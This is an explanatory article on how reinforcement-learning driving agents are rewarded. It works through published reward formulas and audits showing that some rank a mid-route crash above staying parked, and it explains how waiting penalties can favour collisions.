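# Progress and collision rewards for driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the risky driving they can produce

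## How a driving agent is rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and over many repetitions changes its behaviour to increase the total. In research on autonomous driving, the agent controls a car, the environment is nearly always a simulator, and the number comes from a reward function, a formula in which the designer tries to express what good driving is. Most of these formulas add to the reward when the car moves along the road and subtract from it when the car hits something. The agent's driving depends a good deal on the relative size of those two terms and on what happens to the total when a drive ends.

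Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* for training driving agents by reinforcement learning. Planners built from hand-written rules need another rule for each unusual situation. Planners that imitate recorded driving do worse than rule-based ones, and a common explanation is that their small errors lead them into situations the recordings never covered. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from the consequences of its own driving, but someone has to assign numerical values to those consequences.

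### One drive, a tenth of a second at a time

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), for example, an agent driving a simulated car on a city street receives an observation every 0.1 seconds. The observation contains the car's speed and size, the next two points on its route, the colour of any traffic light, the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, and the 200 nearest pieces of road, all within 100 metres. A neural network, called the policy, uses this observation to choose an action, which combines one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² with one of thirteen steering angles up to 38 degrees to either side. The simulator then advances the car and the rest of the traffic by 0.1 seconds, and the reward function produces one number.

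What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of these numbers over a drive. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write it in the standard way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37 percent of its value, and a reward thirty seconds away counts for 5 percent. Since traffic is unpredictable, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The penalty for a crash is therefore multiplied by the probability of the crash, so a penalty of 10 with a one in a hundred chance of occurring lowers the expected return by 0.1.

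An episode is a single drive from start to finish. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers, lists the usual ways an episode ends: the car collides, leaves the road, arrives, or runs out of time. Some designers also end the episode when the car has stood still for 30 to 60 seconds. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends. If a crash ends the episode, then besides any penalty for the crash itself, the agent misses all the rewards and avoids all the penalties it would have received on the rest of the route. Sisask and colleagues stop their episodes after 20, 30 or 40 seconds. To keep this time limit from having the same effect, they add an estimate of the total reward the agent would have received on the rest of the drive.

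More than 80 percent of the studies in the review use model-free algorithms, which improve the policy directly from experience without learning a model of how traffic behaves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is among the most popular. It collects a batch of driving data, estimates which actions led to a higher return than expected, makes those actions more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

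### Why rewards are dense

A sparse reward is given only at rare events, such as a crash or the end of the route, while a dense reward is given at nearly every step. Reward shaping adds reward to guide how the agent drives, for instance for pointing along the lane, rather than to measure what the drive achieved. Dense rewards are often shaped, but they don't have to be. A reward for metres gained along the route is dense but not shaped, because it measures something the designer wants.

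*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) formalizes the underlying problem using two functions. The agent trains on a reward function, and a separate fitness function scores the completed drive, in that paper by the rate of successful trips. A good reward function is one whose trained policy reaches the highest fitness. The two functions aren't mathematically guaranteed to agree, so a policy can collect a lot of reward while its fitness stays poor. Most problems with driving rewards are of this kind.

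A simpler reward, based only on arriving and not crashing, makes learning difficult at the beginning of training, when the policy steers more or less at random. The agent almost never arrives, so it almost never receives the reward for arriving. When it crashes, it receives a single penalty after perhaps a hundred decisions, with nothing to show which few contributed. *DriveMind* (2025) discusses a purely negative reward, −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Learning with it is very slow, and the best strategy is often to stay still, since a parked car already scores the maximum. Researchers still use that reward as a baseline, for example in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026).

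Early driving agents did get by on little more than forward speed and an episode that ended at the first infraction. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this worked only on roads without other moving traffic. Once other cars and pedestrians were present, designers found that such rewards gave too little guidance and added terms for speed, position, orientation and comfort. (Jaeger and colleagues themselves went on to dispute that the extra terms are necessary.)

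### What the terms measure

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms into four groups: progress, safety, comfort and traffic rules.

The plainest progress term is a bonus on arrival. Because it is sparse, designers usually add or substitute something that accrues at each step, such as distance travelled, current speed, closeness to a target speed, or a small charge for each moment that passes. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a typical pair:

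distance reward = β_d × (s_t − s_{t−1}), and speed reward = β_s × v / v_max

The first term counts the metres gained along the centre line of the lane since the previous step, and the second grows with speed up to a v_max of 80 km/h. The β's are weights. Both terms apply only when the car drives in the correct direction, because a reward for speed or distance alone would also accrue to a car heading away from its destination. Rewarding a decrease in straight-line distance to the goal only partly fixes this, because roads bend. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer distance along the route. A target speed can also be unsuitable for the conditions, because designers mostly take it from the speed limit, which stays the same in fog or in a queue.

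For safety, the most common formula is a fixed negative number at contact and zero otherwise, so a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at full speed. Some designers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and objects. Others make the penalty depend on speed, as in −x × (v² + 0.5), where x is a constant. With v in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is then 201 times the penalty at a standstill. Sisask and colleagues use −C × (1 + 0.1v), which only doubles over the same range.

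All of these formulas penalise only contact, so a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres receives the same reward as one that leaves two metres. To penalise the danger itself, a designer can use time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. The term is zero above some threshold and negative below it, often in proportion to 1 divided by the time to collision, so that half a second brings four times the penalty of two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues favour this measure over plain distance because a short time to collision nearly always means that the driver must react, whereas a short gap may be harmless. However, a car that tailgates at exactly the speed of the vehicle in front has an infinite time to collision and receives no penalty. The reviewers recommend combining a dense term for risk with a sparse penalty for the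 crash.

Comfort terms penalise strong acceleration, large or jittery steering movements, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Sisask and colleagues, for example, subtract a small amount at every step in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². These terms do not take into account the reason for a manoeuvre, so a penalty on hard braking also applies to an emergency stop that prevents a crash. Nine of the publications in the 2024 review leave comfort out altogether.

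The last group covers lane keeping, speed limits, minimum following distance, right of way and red lights. A common lane-keeping reward is −β_c × |y| / w, where y is the sideways distance from the lane centre and w is the lane width. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward that handles several traffic laws at once or that relaxes a rule when circumstances call for it, such as when a driver has to cross a line to get round a broken-down lorry. None of the rewards strictly enforced a speed limit either. The penalty depends on how far the agent exceeds the limit, so the agent can still speed where the gain is larger than the penalty.

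The boundaries between the groups are loose. Delavari and colleagues file deviation from the lane centre under safety, while Zhu and Zhao had it under traffic rules. The frequencies are clearer. Counting the papers that Delavari and colleagues cite for each term gives this picture of research in CARLA, the most widely used simulator:

| Term | Dense or sparse | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | Sparse | 72 |
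| Speed control | Dense | 59 |
| Deviation from lane centre or path | Dense | 38 |
| Heading aligned with the lane | Dense | 31 |
| Arrival at the goal | Sparse | 26 |
| Steering cost | Dense | 21 |
| Distance travelled towards the goal | Dense | 14 |
| Jerk | Dense | 4 |
| Distance to close obstacles | Dense | 3 |

Collision and speed were already the most common terms for safety and efficiency when Zhu and Zhao surveyed the field in 2021. In the table, 72 papers penalize collisions and three reward distance from nearby obstacles, while the reviewers cite only two that penalize a low time to collision. The typical driving agent has a continuous incentive to keep up its speed but learns about danger mainly when it hits something.

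### A complete reward, worked through

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, publish a dense reward with nearly all its numbers. They trained their agent in a simulator called MetaDrive on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. For each 0.1-second step the reward is

R = 0.7 × speed term + 0.1 × metres advanced + terminal reward

The speed term is 1 − |v − v_des| / v_des, where v_des is the desired speed. It equals 1 at the desired speed and falls to 0 at a standstill and at double the desired speed. Driving the wrong way reverses the sign of the speed and progress terms. The terminal reward, given when the episode ends, is +25 for arrival, −15 for leaving the road, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

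Li and Okhrin also penalise jerk. The agent plans manoeuvres of up to two seconds, and the penalty for each plan is the sum of the size of the jerk over its n steps, multiplied by 0.1n and by a weight of 0.05. A two-second plan has 20 steps, so a constant jerk of 2 m/s³ adds up to 40. The penalty is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 × 40 = 4 points, about a quarter of the 16 points the agent earns for two seconds at the desired speed.

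Suppose a car makes two drives on a straight 200-metre route. The paper's parameter lists include neither a desired speed nor a discount factor, so assume a desired speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), which the car holds from the first step without jerk. Also assume that each step counts once and that any discounting applies per step. The car then earns 0.7 for speed and 0.1 for progress every tenth of a second. In the first drive, it arrives after 20 seconds. The second drive is identical until the car hits a vehicle after 10 seconds.

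| | Arrives after 200 m | Hits a vehicle after 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 140 | 70 |
| Progress | 20 | 10 |
| Jerk | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal reward | +25 | −10 |
| Return without discounting | 185 | 70 |
| Return with γ = 0.99 | 72.7 | 47.0 |

The reward ranks the two drives correctly, but the collision penalty accounts for only 10 of the 115 points between them. Another 25 come from the missed arrival bonus, and the remaining 80 are reward the car would have earned by driving on. At the desired speed, the car earns 10 points in 1.25 seconds. Discounting narrows the gap to about 26 points because the arrival and the crash both happen long after the start. If the car had hit a pedestrian instead of a vehicle, the undiscounted return would have been 65 instead of 70.

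The same formula gives 0 to a car that never moves, so it scores the drive that ends in a collision much higher than no drive at all. Knox and colleagues centred their audit of published rewards on this comparison. Li and Okhrin also train the agent under a separate limit on the risk it creates, so they do not rely on the reward alone for safety.

### Adding and multiplying

Li and Okhrin's formula is a weighted sum, like most reward formulas in the field. Many papers in the 2024 review add their terms without weights, while others give each term a weight. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) observes that most published rewards, including those that language models write, still combine everything into one number.

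In a weighted sum, enough of one term can always make up for a shortfall in another, even when the two measure very different things. In the example, twelve and a half steps of good driving offset one collision with a vehicle, whether or not anyone intended that ratio. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that designers have no intuitive guide for choosing the weights, and that the best weights may differ from one manoeuvre to the next. Designers can infer the weights from recordings of expert drivers, but this requires heavy computation and a diverse set of recordings.

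The alternative is to multiply. Jaeger and colleagues use

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 as long as the car meets some condition, such as staying within the speed limit. T is a small penalty at the end of the episode, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. If the car covers 0.5% of the route in a step while a factor of 0.8 applies for speeding, it earns 0.4. If a factor of 0.5 also applies for straying from its lane, it earns 0.2.

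Multiplying progress by these factors differs from adding the terms in two ways. A stationary car earns nothing, however well it keeps its lane, because its progress is zero, whereas under a sum it would keep collecting the lane reward. The total reward is also limited, because the car can complete at most 100 percent of the route. A speeding car could offset the factor of 0.8 within a single step by going a quarter faster, but if it speeds all the way, it finishes with a total of 80. The drawback of multiplication is that if a factor can drop to 0 for something an untrained agent cannot avoid, such as a jerky ride, the agent receives no reward and has nothing to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep such factors above zero.

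A third option is to rank the objectives strictly and consider comfort or progress only once safety has reached a set threshold. This removes the need for weights, but the designer must pick the thresholds.

### The simulators

Four simulators account for most of the evidence on these rewards, and they differ in what they simulate and how fast.

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on a video-game engine. It renders towns with weather, traffic and pedestrians, models the car's physics, and provides simulated cameras and laser scanners. Its standard benchmarks report route completion and a driving score, which is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. This realism makes CARLA slow. In the version Jaeger and colleagues started from, restarting an episode could take up to 60 seconds.

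nuPlan replays recorded everyday traffic. The other vehicles either follow their recordings regardless of what the agent does or react to it, and researchers report the two scores separately.

Waymax, developed at Waymo, and PufferDrive represent the world as vehicles, lanes and lines on a map rather than as images. This makes them less realistic but lets them simulate much more driving. PufferDrive is designed for self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars. One of the models that Sisask and colleagues trained with it gathered 630 years of driving experience in at most ten days on a single graphics processor.

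## Published rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training anything, by calculating the return it gives to particular drives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2022; preprint 2021). They collected 19 papers: every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, plus some from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten, published between 2017 and 2020, to examine closely. Only one gave its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode in full, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

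They looked for eight problems, five of which count as flaws: reward shaping that may change which policy is best, ranking two drives differently than people do, tolerating more risk than people do, loopholes that a trained agent exploits, and leaving out something that matters. The other three are only warning signs: counting the same outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and publishing an incomplete description of the learning task.

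### Parked, or crashed halfway

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often tell immediately which of two drives is better. A preference comparison checks whether the reward function gives the better drive the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that any legitimate stakeholder would prefer the parked car.

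The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards; the tenth came from a task in which collisions appear to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to the crash than to the parked car. The returns below come from the appendix by Knox and colleagues, except for one corrected figure. The last column, which uses arithmetic from the same appendix, gives the distance a car has to drive to offset one collision penalty.

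| Task and year | Parked | Crashed halfway | Arrived | Collision penalty | Distance to earn it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 2,326 | no pay for driving |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 10 | no pay for driving |
| CARLA, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | 0.00002 | 0.02 mm |
| Roundabout, 2019 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | 10 | 1 m |
| Town driving from camera images, 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | 100 | 3 m |
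| Highway with overtaking, 2019 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 | 10 | 7 m |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 | 50 | 111 m |
| Town driving with traffic lights, 2020 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.8 m |
| Racing game, 2018 | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 | none | none needed |

The figure for the crash in the crowd is corrected. The appendix gives −515.71, the return for a collision at zero speed. At the car's average speed, the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the result Knox and colleagues publish. The racing game should not be held to road safety standards, because it is a video game.

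In five of the seven rewards that score a crashed car above a parked one, the crashed car receives 49 to 50 percent of the successful car's total, so the crash counts as little more than an early end to the drive. The two rewards that score the parked car higher give nothing for moving. The crowd task subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and another 0.1 for every step in which the car speeds up or slows down. The junction task subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and gives one point for arrival. Because the car earns no points along the way, the collision penalty dominates the total.

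The reward with the motion planner is unusual in that it fails because of a term its designers presumably meant to make driving safer. The term gives the car points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, which come to 7.5 a second on a clear road. Half a trip earns 225 points, more than four times the 50-point penalty for the collision.

Knox and colleagues left out discounting, although eight of the nine papers probably used it in training. Applying the papers' own discount factors to the seven rewards doesn't change which of the two drives scores higher. Discounting shrinks a penalty at the end of the half-trip far more than the reward at the start.

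All nine rewards rank arrival above both other outcomes, so an agent that can drive the route safely has good reason to do so. The wrong order matters when the agent can't, because under those seven rewards a policy that crashes halfway through every trip still earns more than one that never sets off. No level of danger therefore makes it better to stay parked. Knox and colleagues caution that a wrong ranking shows that a flaw exists, but that the flaw's severity depends on how strongly people feel about the two drives.

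### The reward in the 2017 CARLA paper

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator of that name and trained a driving agent in it by reinforcement learning. Their reward is a weighted sum of five changes from one step to the next. In the notation of Knox and colleagues it reads

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the number of metres gained along the shortest route, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in the proportion of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the oncoming lane. An episode ends when the car collides, arrives, or uses up the time needed to cover the route at 10 km/h.

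On a one-kilometre route, a car that covers half the distance and reaches 60 km/h earns 500 points for progress and 3 for the gain in speed. If it then crashes and ends up entirely in the oncoming lane, with damage rising from 0 to its maximum of 1, it loses 2 points for the lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

The penalty for driving fully onto the sidewalk is thus 100,000 times the penalty for wrecking the car. Knox and colleagues assumed that damage runs from 0 to 1, but it would have to reach about 25 million before the crashed car scored as low as the parked one.

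This reward discourages crashing through the loss of the points for the rest of the route, and that loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. Compared with arriving, a car that crashes at the halfway point loses 502 points, while one that crashes one metre before the end loses 3, including 2 for the lane.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues evaluated the agent by the average distance it drove between infractions, and they counted collisions with pedestrians, cars and static objects separately. The evaluation therefore gave weight to events that counted for little in the training reward. The agent learned with the A3C algorithm over 12 days of simulated driving, according to the simulator's website, CARLA (2018). The Computer Vision Center's *The car in the matrix* (2017) reports the conclusion that out-of-the-box reinforcement learning was not sufficient for driving, given how much more data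 this agent had used.

These results don't show how much of the trouble came from the reward. Knox and colleagues point out that most of the closely examined papers with shaped rewards compared their policies on measures other than return. If a policy in such a paper collides often, the algorithm may have failed to maximise its reward, or it may have succeeded in maximising a bad one.

### The indifference point

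A car that decides to set off faces a small chance of a crash, not a certain one. To find out how large a chance a reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues brought in the successful trip as well. Suppose that a policy arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and parking have equal value when

G(parked) = p × G(arrived) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

where G is the return. Utility theory guarantees that such a p exists whenever the crash ranks below parking and arrival ranks above it. The indifference point is then a crash risk of 1 − p. A policy with a higher risk scores worse than a parked car, and a policy with a lower risk scores better.

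Distance is easier to grasp than probability. For every crash at the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) complete trips, plus the half-trip that ended in the crash. If the route is L kilometres long,

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

For the junction reward, the equation becomes −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. This reward favours driving as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts. The left turn is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres. Its indifference point is therefore 1.02 km per collision, the strictest of the nine.

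Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a deliberately low standard, the estimated distance a drunk teenager drives per collision. They took the distance that American drivers aged 16 and 17 cover per collision and divided it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk. All nine rewards favour driving over parking even for a car that crashes more often than this standard. The strictest still does so for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

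The exact distances depend on assumptions, and Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others. Both of the rewards with an indifference point penalize time, so a parked car's score depends on how long the episode lasts. The junction paper limits an episode to 20 seconds where the view is clear and 60 seconds where something blocks it. Using the longer limit, with all else unchanged, lowers the indifference point from 0.11 to about 0.05 km. The crowd reward's collision penalty also depends on speed, and the car in that task averages only 1.35 m/s, roughly walking pace. If it hit someone at 10 m/s instead, the indifference point would rise to about 45 km, still far below the drunk teenager's figure.

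Knox and colleagues make a more important assumption when they score the parked car in the crowd task at −120, as if the episode ended after two minutes. The time limit did not work that way in the original training. For the highway task, they assume that not driving returns 0. If the same applied to the crowd task, parking would score higher than even a successful trip, which returns −31, so the reward would favor parking however low the crash rate. It would still misrepresent what people want, but by being too cautious rather than too tolerant of crashes.

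### What a human crash rate would require

Many rewards resemble a simpler case in which a parked car earns 0 and driving earns a fixed amount per kilometre. The following derivation is arithmetic from the two equations above, and the audit does not contain it. Let driving earn r points per kilometre and let a collision cost C points. Arrival then returns rL, and a crash halfway returns rL/2 − C. Putting these into the equation for indifference gives

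p / (1 − p) = (C − rL/2) / rL = C / rL − 0.5

Adding 0.5 and multiplying by L leaves

km per collision at indifference = C / r

The route length cancels out. The car has to drive just far enough between collisions for its reward to offset the penalty. The formula holds only if C is greater than rL/2, half the reward for a full trip. With a smaller penalty, a crash scores higher than parking, and there is no indifference point.

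Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre, as the CARLA reward does, and deducts 100 points for a collision. Then r is 1,000 and the indifference point is 0.1 km per collision. A car that crashes halfway along its route scores less than a parked car only if the route is shorter than 200 metres. On a one-kilometre route, it scores 400 points more.

The human crash rates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). In the United States in 2014 and 2015, drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, drivers in their fifties had 315, and drivers in their sixties had 241, the lowest rate of any age group. The table lists each rate as kilometres per crash, with the penalty that would put the indifference point at that distance.

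| Driver | Km per crash | Penalty needed at 1 point per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17 and drunk (37 times the risk) | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Aged 16–17 | 112,000 | 112 million |
| Aged 50–59 | 511,000 | 511 million |
| Aged 60–69 | 668,000 | 668 million |

By these numbers the drunk teenager crashes about once every 3,000 km, so the strictest reward in the audit tolerates nearly 3,000 times as many crashes. Knox and colleagues put the figure at 2,000 and describe their estimate as rough. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because police never hear of many small collisions, whereas a simulator can register every contact. But even if people had ten times as many collisions as police record, a penalty matched to a sober 16-year-old's crash rate would still be 11 million points.

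Only the ratio of the progress reward to the collision penalty matters, so a designer could keep the penalty at 100 and match the sober teenager's level of risk by giving 1 point for every 1,100 km.

To avoid inventing such ratios, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth, say, a dollar, by the same formula the car could cause at most one death per 11.6 million km. Drivers aged 16 and 17 are involved in a fatal crash about once per 43 million km, so a reward built on these prices would still be too lenient, but by a factor of about four instead of thousands.

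### Whether a large penalty keeps the car parked

Knox and colleagues themselves raise an objection to collision penalties in the millions. An untrained policy crashes constantly. If each crash brings a huge penalty, the algorithm correctly learns that its driving is not safe enough, and the car stops moving. A car that doesn't move gains no experience, so its driving never improves. On this view, the agent can learn to drive only if the reward penalizes collisions lightly.

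At 1 point per metre, a policy early in training that crashes every 500 metres scores higher by staying parked once the collision penalty exceeds 500. With the sober teenager's penalty of 112 million, parking scores higher until the policy can drive 112,000 km between collisions.

Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can raise the collision penalty during training. The penalty would start small, grow as the driving improves, and stop at the value that reflects what people would accept on a real road. They add that whether a penalty discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the agent drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner is too small once the agent improves. The true reward is part of the task definition and should not vary with the agent's skill. Temporarily reducing the penalty is a form of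 shaping, and once the reduction ends, the true reward determines which policies are best.

This remains a proposal. The audit contains no training runs, and Knox and colleagues leave it to future research to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks. The last stage of such a schedule would also be the hardest, because an agent learns poorly from an enormous penalty that almost never occurs.

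### Shaping

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications shaped their rewards, two more arguably did, and four did not. They admit that the classification is subjective when a paper doesn't discuss shaping. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake, avoid changing lanes, or keep away from other vehicles. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but there are exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

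Knox and colleagues distinguish a reward for staying near the lane centre from one for saving fuel, which might seem open to the same criticism because it discourages a driver from accelerating out of danger. People care about the cost of fuel, and if the designer weights it correctly, the benefit of avoiding a collision far outweighs it. Closeness to the lane centre has no value of its own, so an agent can collect more of that reward while the drive as a whole gets worse.

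Safe methods of shaping guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with or without the extra reward. These methods require the designer to write the shaping reward separately from the true one. Eight of the ten closely examined papers had shaped rewards, but none of the eight made that separation or discussed a guarantee, and only two acknowledged the shaping at all. One of those two, the racing-game paper, reported that its reward encouraged the car to keep to the middle of the track, so the car did not take the best line.

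All seven rewards that favour the crash are shaped, and the two that favour the parked car are not. In six of the seven, however, the reward for speed or distance outweighs the collision penalty, rather than the lane and steering terms. These nine cases suggest that the size of the rewards given during driving matters more than their kind.

Newer rewards still contain many of the same terms. A 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues lists penalties for entering the oncoming lane and for excessive steering, along with a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect. A list of terms can't show whether newer rewards prefer a crash to staying parked, because that depends on the weights, so the figure of seven in nine applies only to research from 2017 to 2020. However, Li and Okhrin's 2025 reward also prefers the crash.

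### Tuning the reward until the driving looks right

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is why they found no spectacular loopholes, such as a car that circles forever to collect progress reward. A designer would notice the circling and change the reward, but watching a car that usually reaches its destination would not reveal that the reward ranks crashing above parking.

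They object to tuning the reward by trial and error because the reward defines the problem, and designers should not change the problem to suit one attempted solution. A reward tuned this way may also suit only the algorithm and length of training the designer tested it with. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and also when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

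Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the second worry in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Their experiments used a small game instead of driving. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

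Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, a basic algorithm, and ranked the functions by the scores their agents achieved. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Other changes to the discount factor or the learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained on one of these functions averaged a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

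Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for the game in an hour. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain score, but 97 percent of the participants shaped their reward. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

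The participants thought aloud as they worked, which revealed the main source of the failures. Most (83 percent) rated how good each state was and used that rating directly as the reward. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both. With that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

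The game is tiny and, unlike driving, has a known true score, but the same habit may well lie behind the rewards in the audit. One of the two town-driving rewards from 2020 gives up to 1 point for each tenth of a second at the right speed and subtracts 1 point for a crash. The two numbers might seem reasonable for judging a single moment, but a one-kilometre trip at 30 km/h lasts 1,200 tenths of a second, and the reward subtracts the crash penalty only once.

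## When waiting costs more than a crash

Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues criticized favor a crash because the car has already earned so many points by driving. A reward can also favor a crash because the car would lose points by standing still. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an example they credit to Knox and colleagues, in which a single obstacle blocks the lane. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there. An agent that loses a little reward at every step without progress may drive into it, because the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the one penalty for a collision. The paper does not test this example by training an agent on it.

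Penalties for waiting are common. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites rewards that subtract a fixed amount for every time step and others that penalise a speed of zero, both meant to make the agent finish sooner. *BAP-SRL* (2026) still includes a weight for idling in its reward for busy junctions.

### How long the wait has to be

Suppose that the car loses c points for every step it stands still and P points for hitting the obstacle, which ends the episode. The obstacle never moves. Without discounting, a wait of n steps costs cn points, so the collision costs less once

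n > P / c

With c = 0.1 and P = 10, that happens after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second.

Discounting makes the later charges count for less. With a discount factor γ, the wait costs

c + cγ + cγ² + … = c × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

This sum stays below c / (1 − γ) however long the wait lasts. A collision can therefore bring a smaller penalty than an endless wait only if P is less than c / (1 − γ), which is 10 points when c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The table shows how long the car has to wait, at ten steps a second, before the sum exceeds P.

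| Collision penalty | Without discounting | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 s | 7 s |
| 9 | 9 s | 23 s |
| 10 | 10 s | never |
| 25 | 25 s | never |

The agent gains nothing by waiting for a while and then hitting the obstacle. If it waits k steps first, the total penalty is (1 − γᵏ) × c / (1 − γ) + γᵏ × P. This is a weighted average of the penalties for waiting forever and for crashing now, so it can't be lower than both. The best policy is to drive into the obstacle at once below the threshold and to wait forever above it.

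Most real obstructions clear. If the obstacle has a probability q of clearing at each step, the threshold falls to c / (1 − γ(1 − q)). With q = 0.01, the average wait is ten seconds and the threshold is about 5 points. Any reward the car can still earn on the open road lowers it further. A collision penalty of 7 would then keep the car waiting behind ordinary traffic, but not behind a lorry that the agent had learned to recognise as broken down.

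A time limit also caps the total penalty for waiting. The junction reward in the audit by Knox and colleagues subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision. Without discounting, a car would have to wait 200 seconds to lose as many points as it would in a crash, but episodes last at most 60 seconds, which limits the loss from waiting to 3 points.

A crash can score better than waiting only if the car loses points while it waits. If it earns nothing while waiting, waiting returns 0 and a collision returns −P, so waiting is better whatever the penalty P. A diagnostic task in *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the effect of the reward's sign. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. When every step earns −1, its return is highest if it ends the episode immediately, and when every step earns +1, its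 return is highest if it carries on. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same bias in trained agents. In one task, agents with only negative rewards finished their episodes sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

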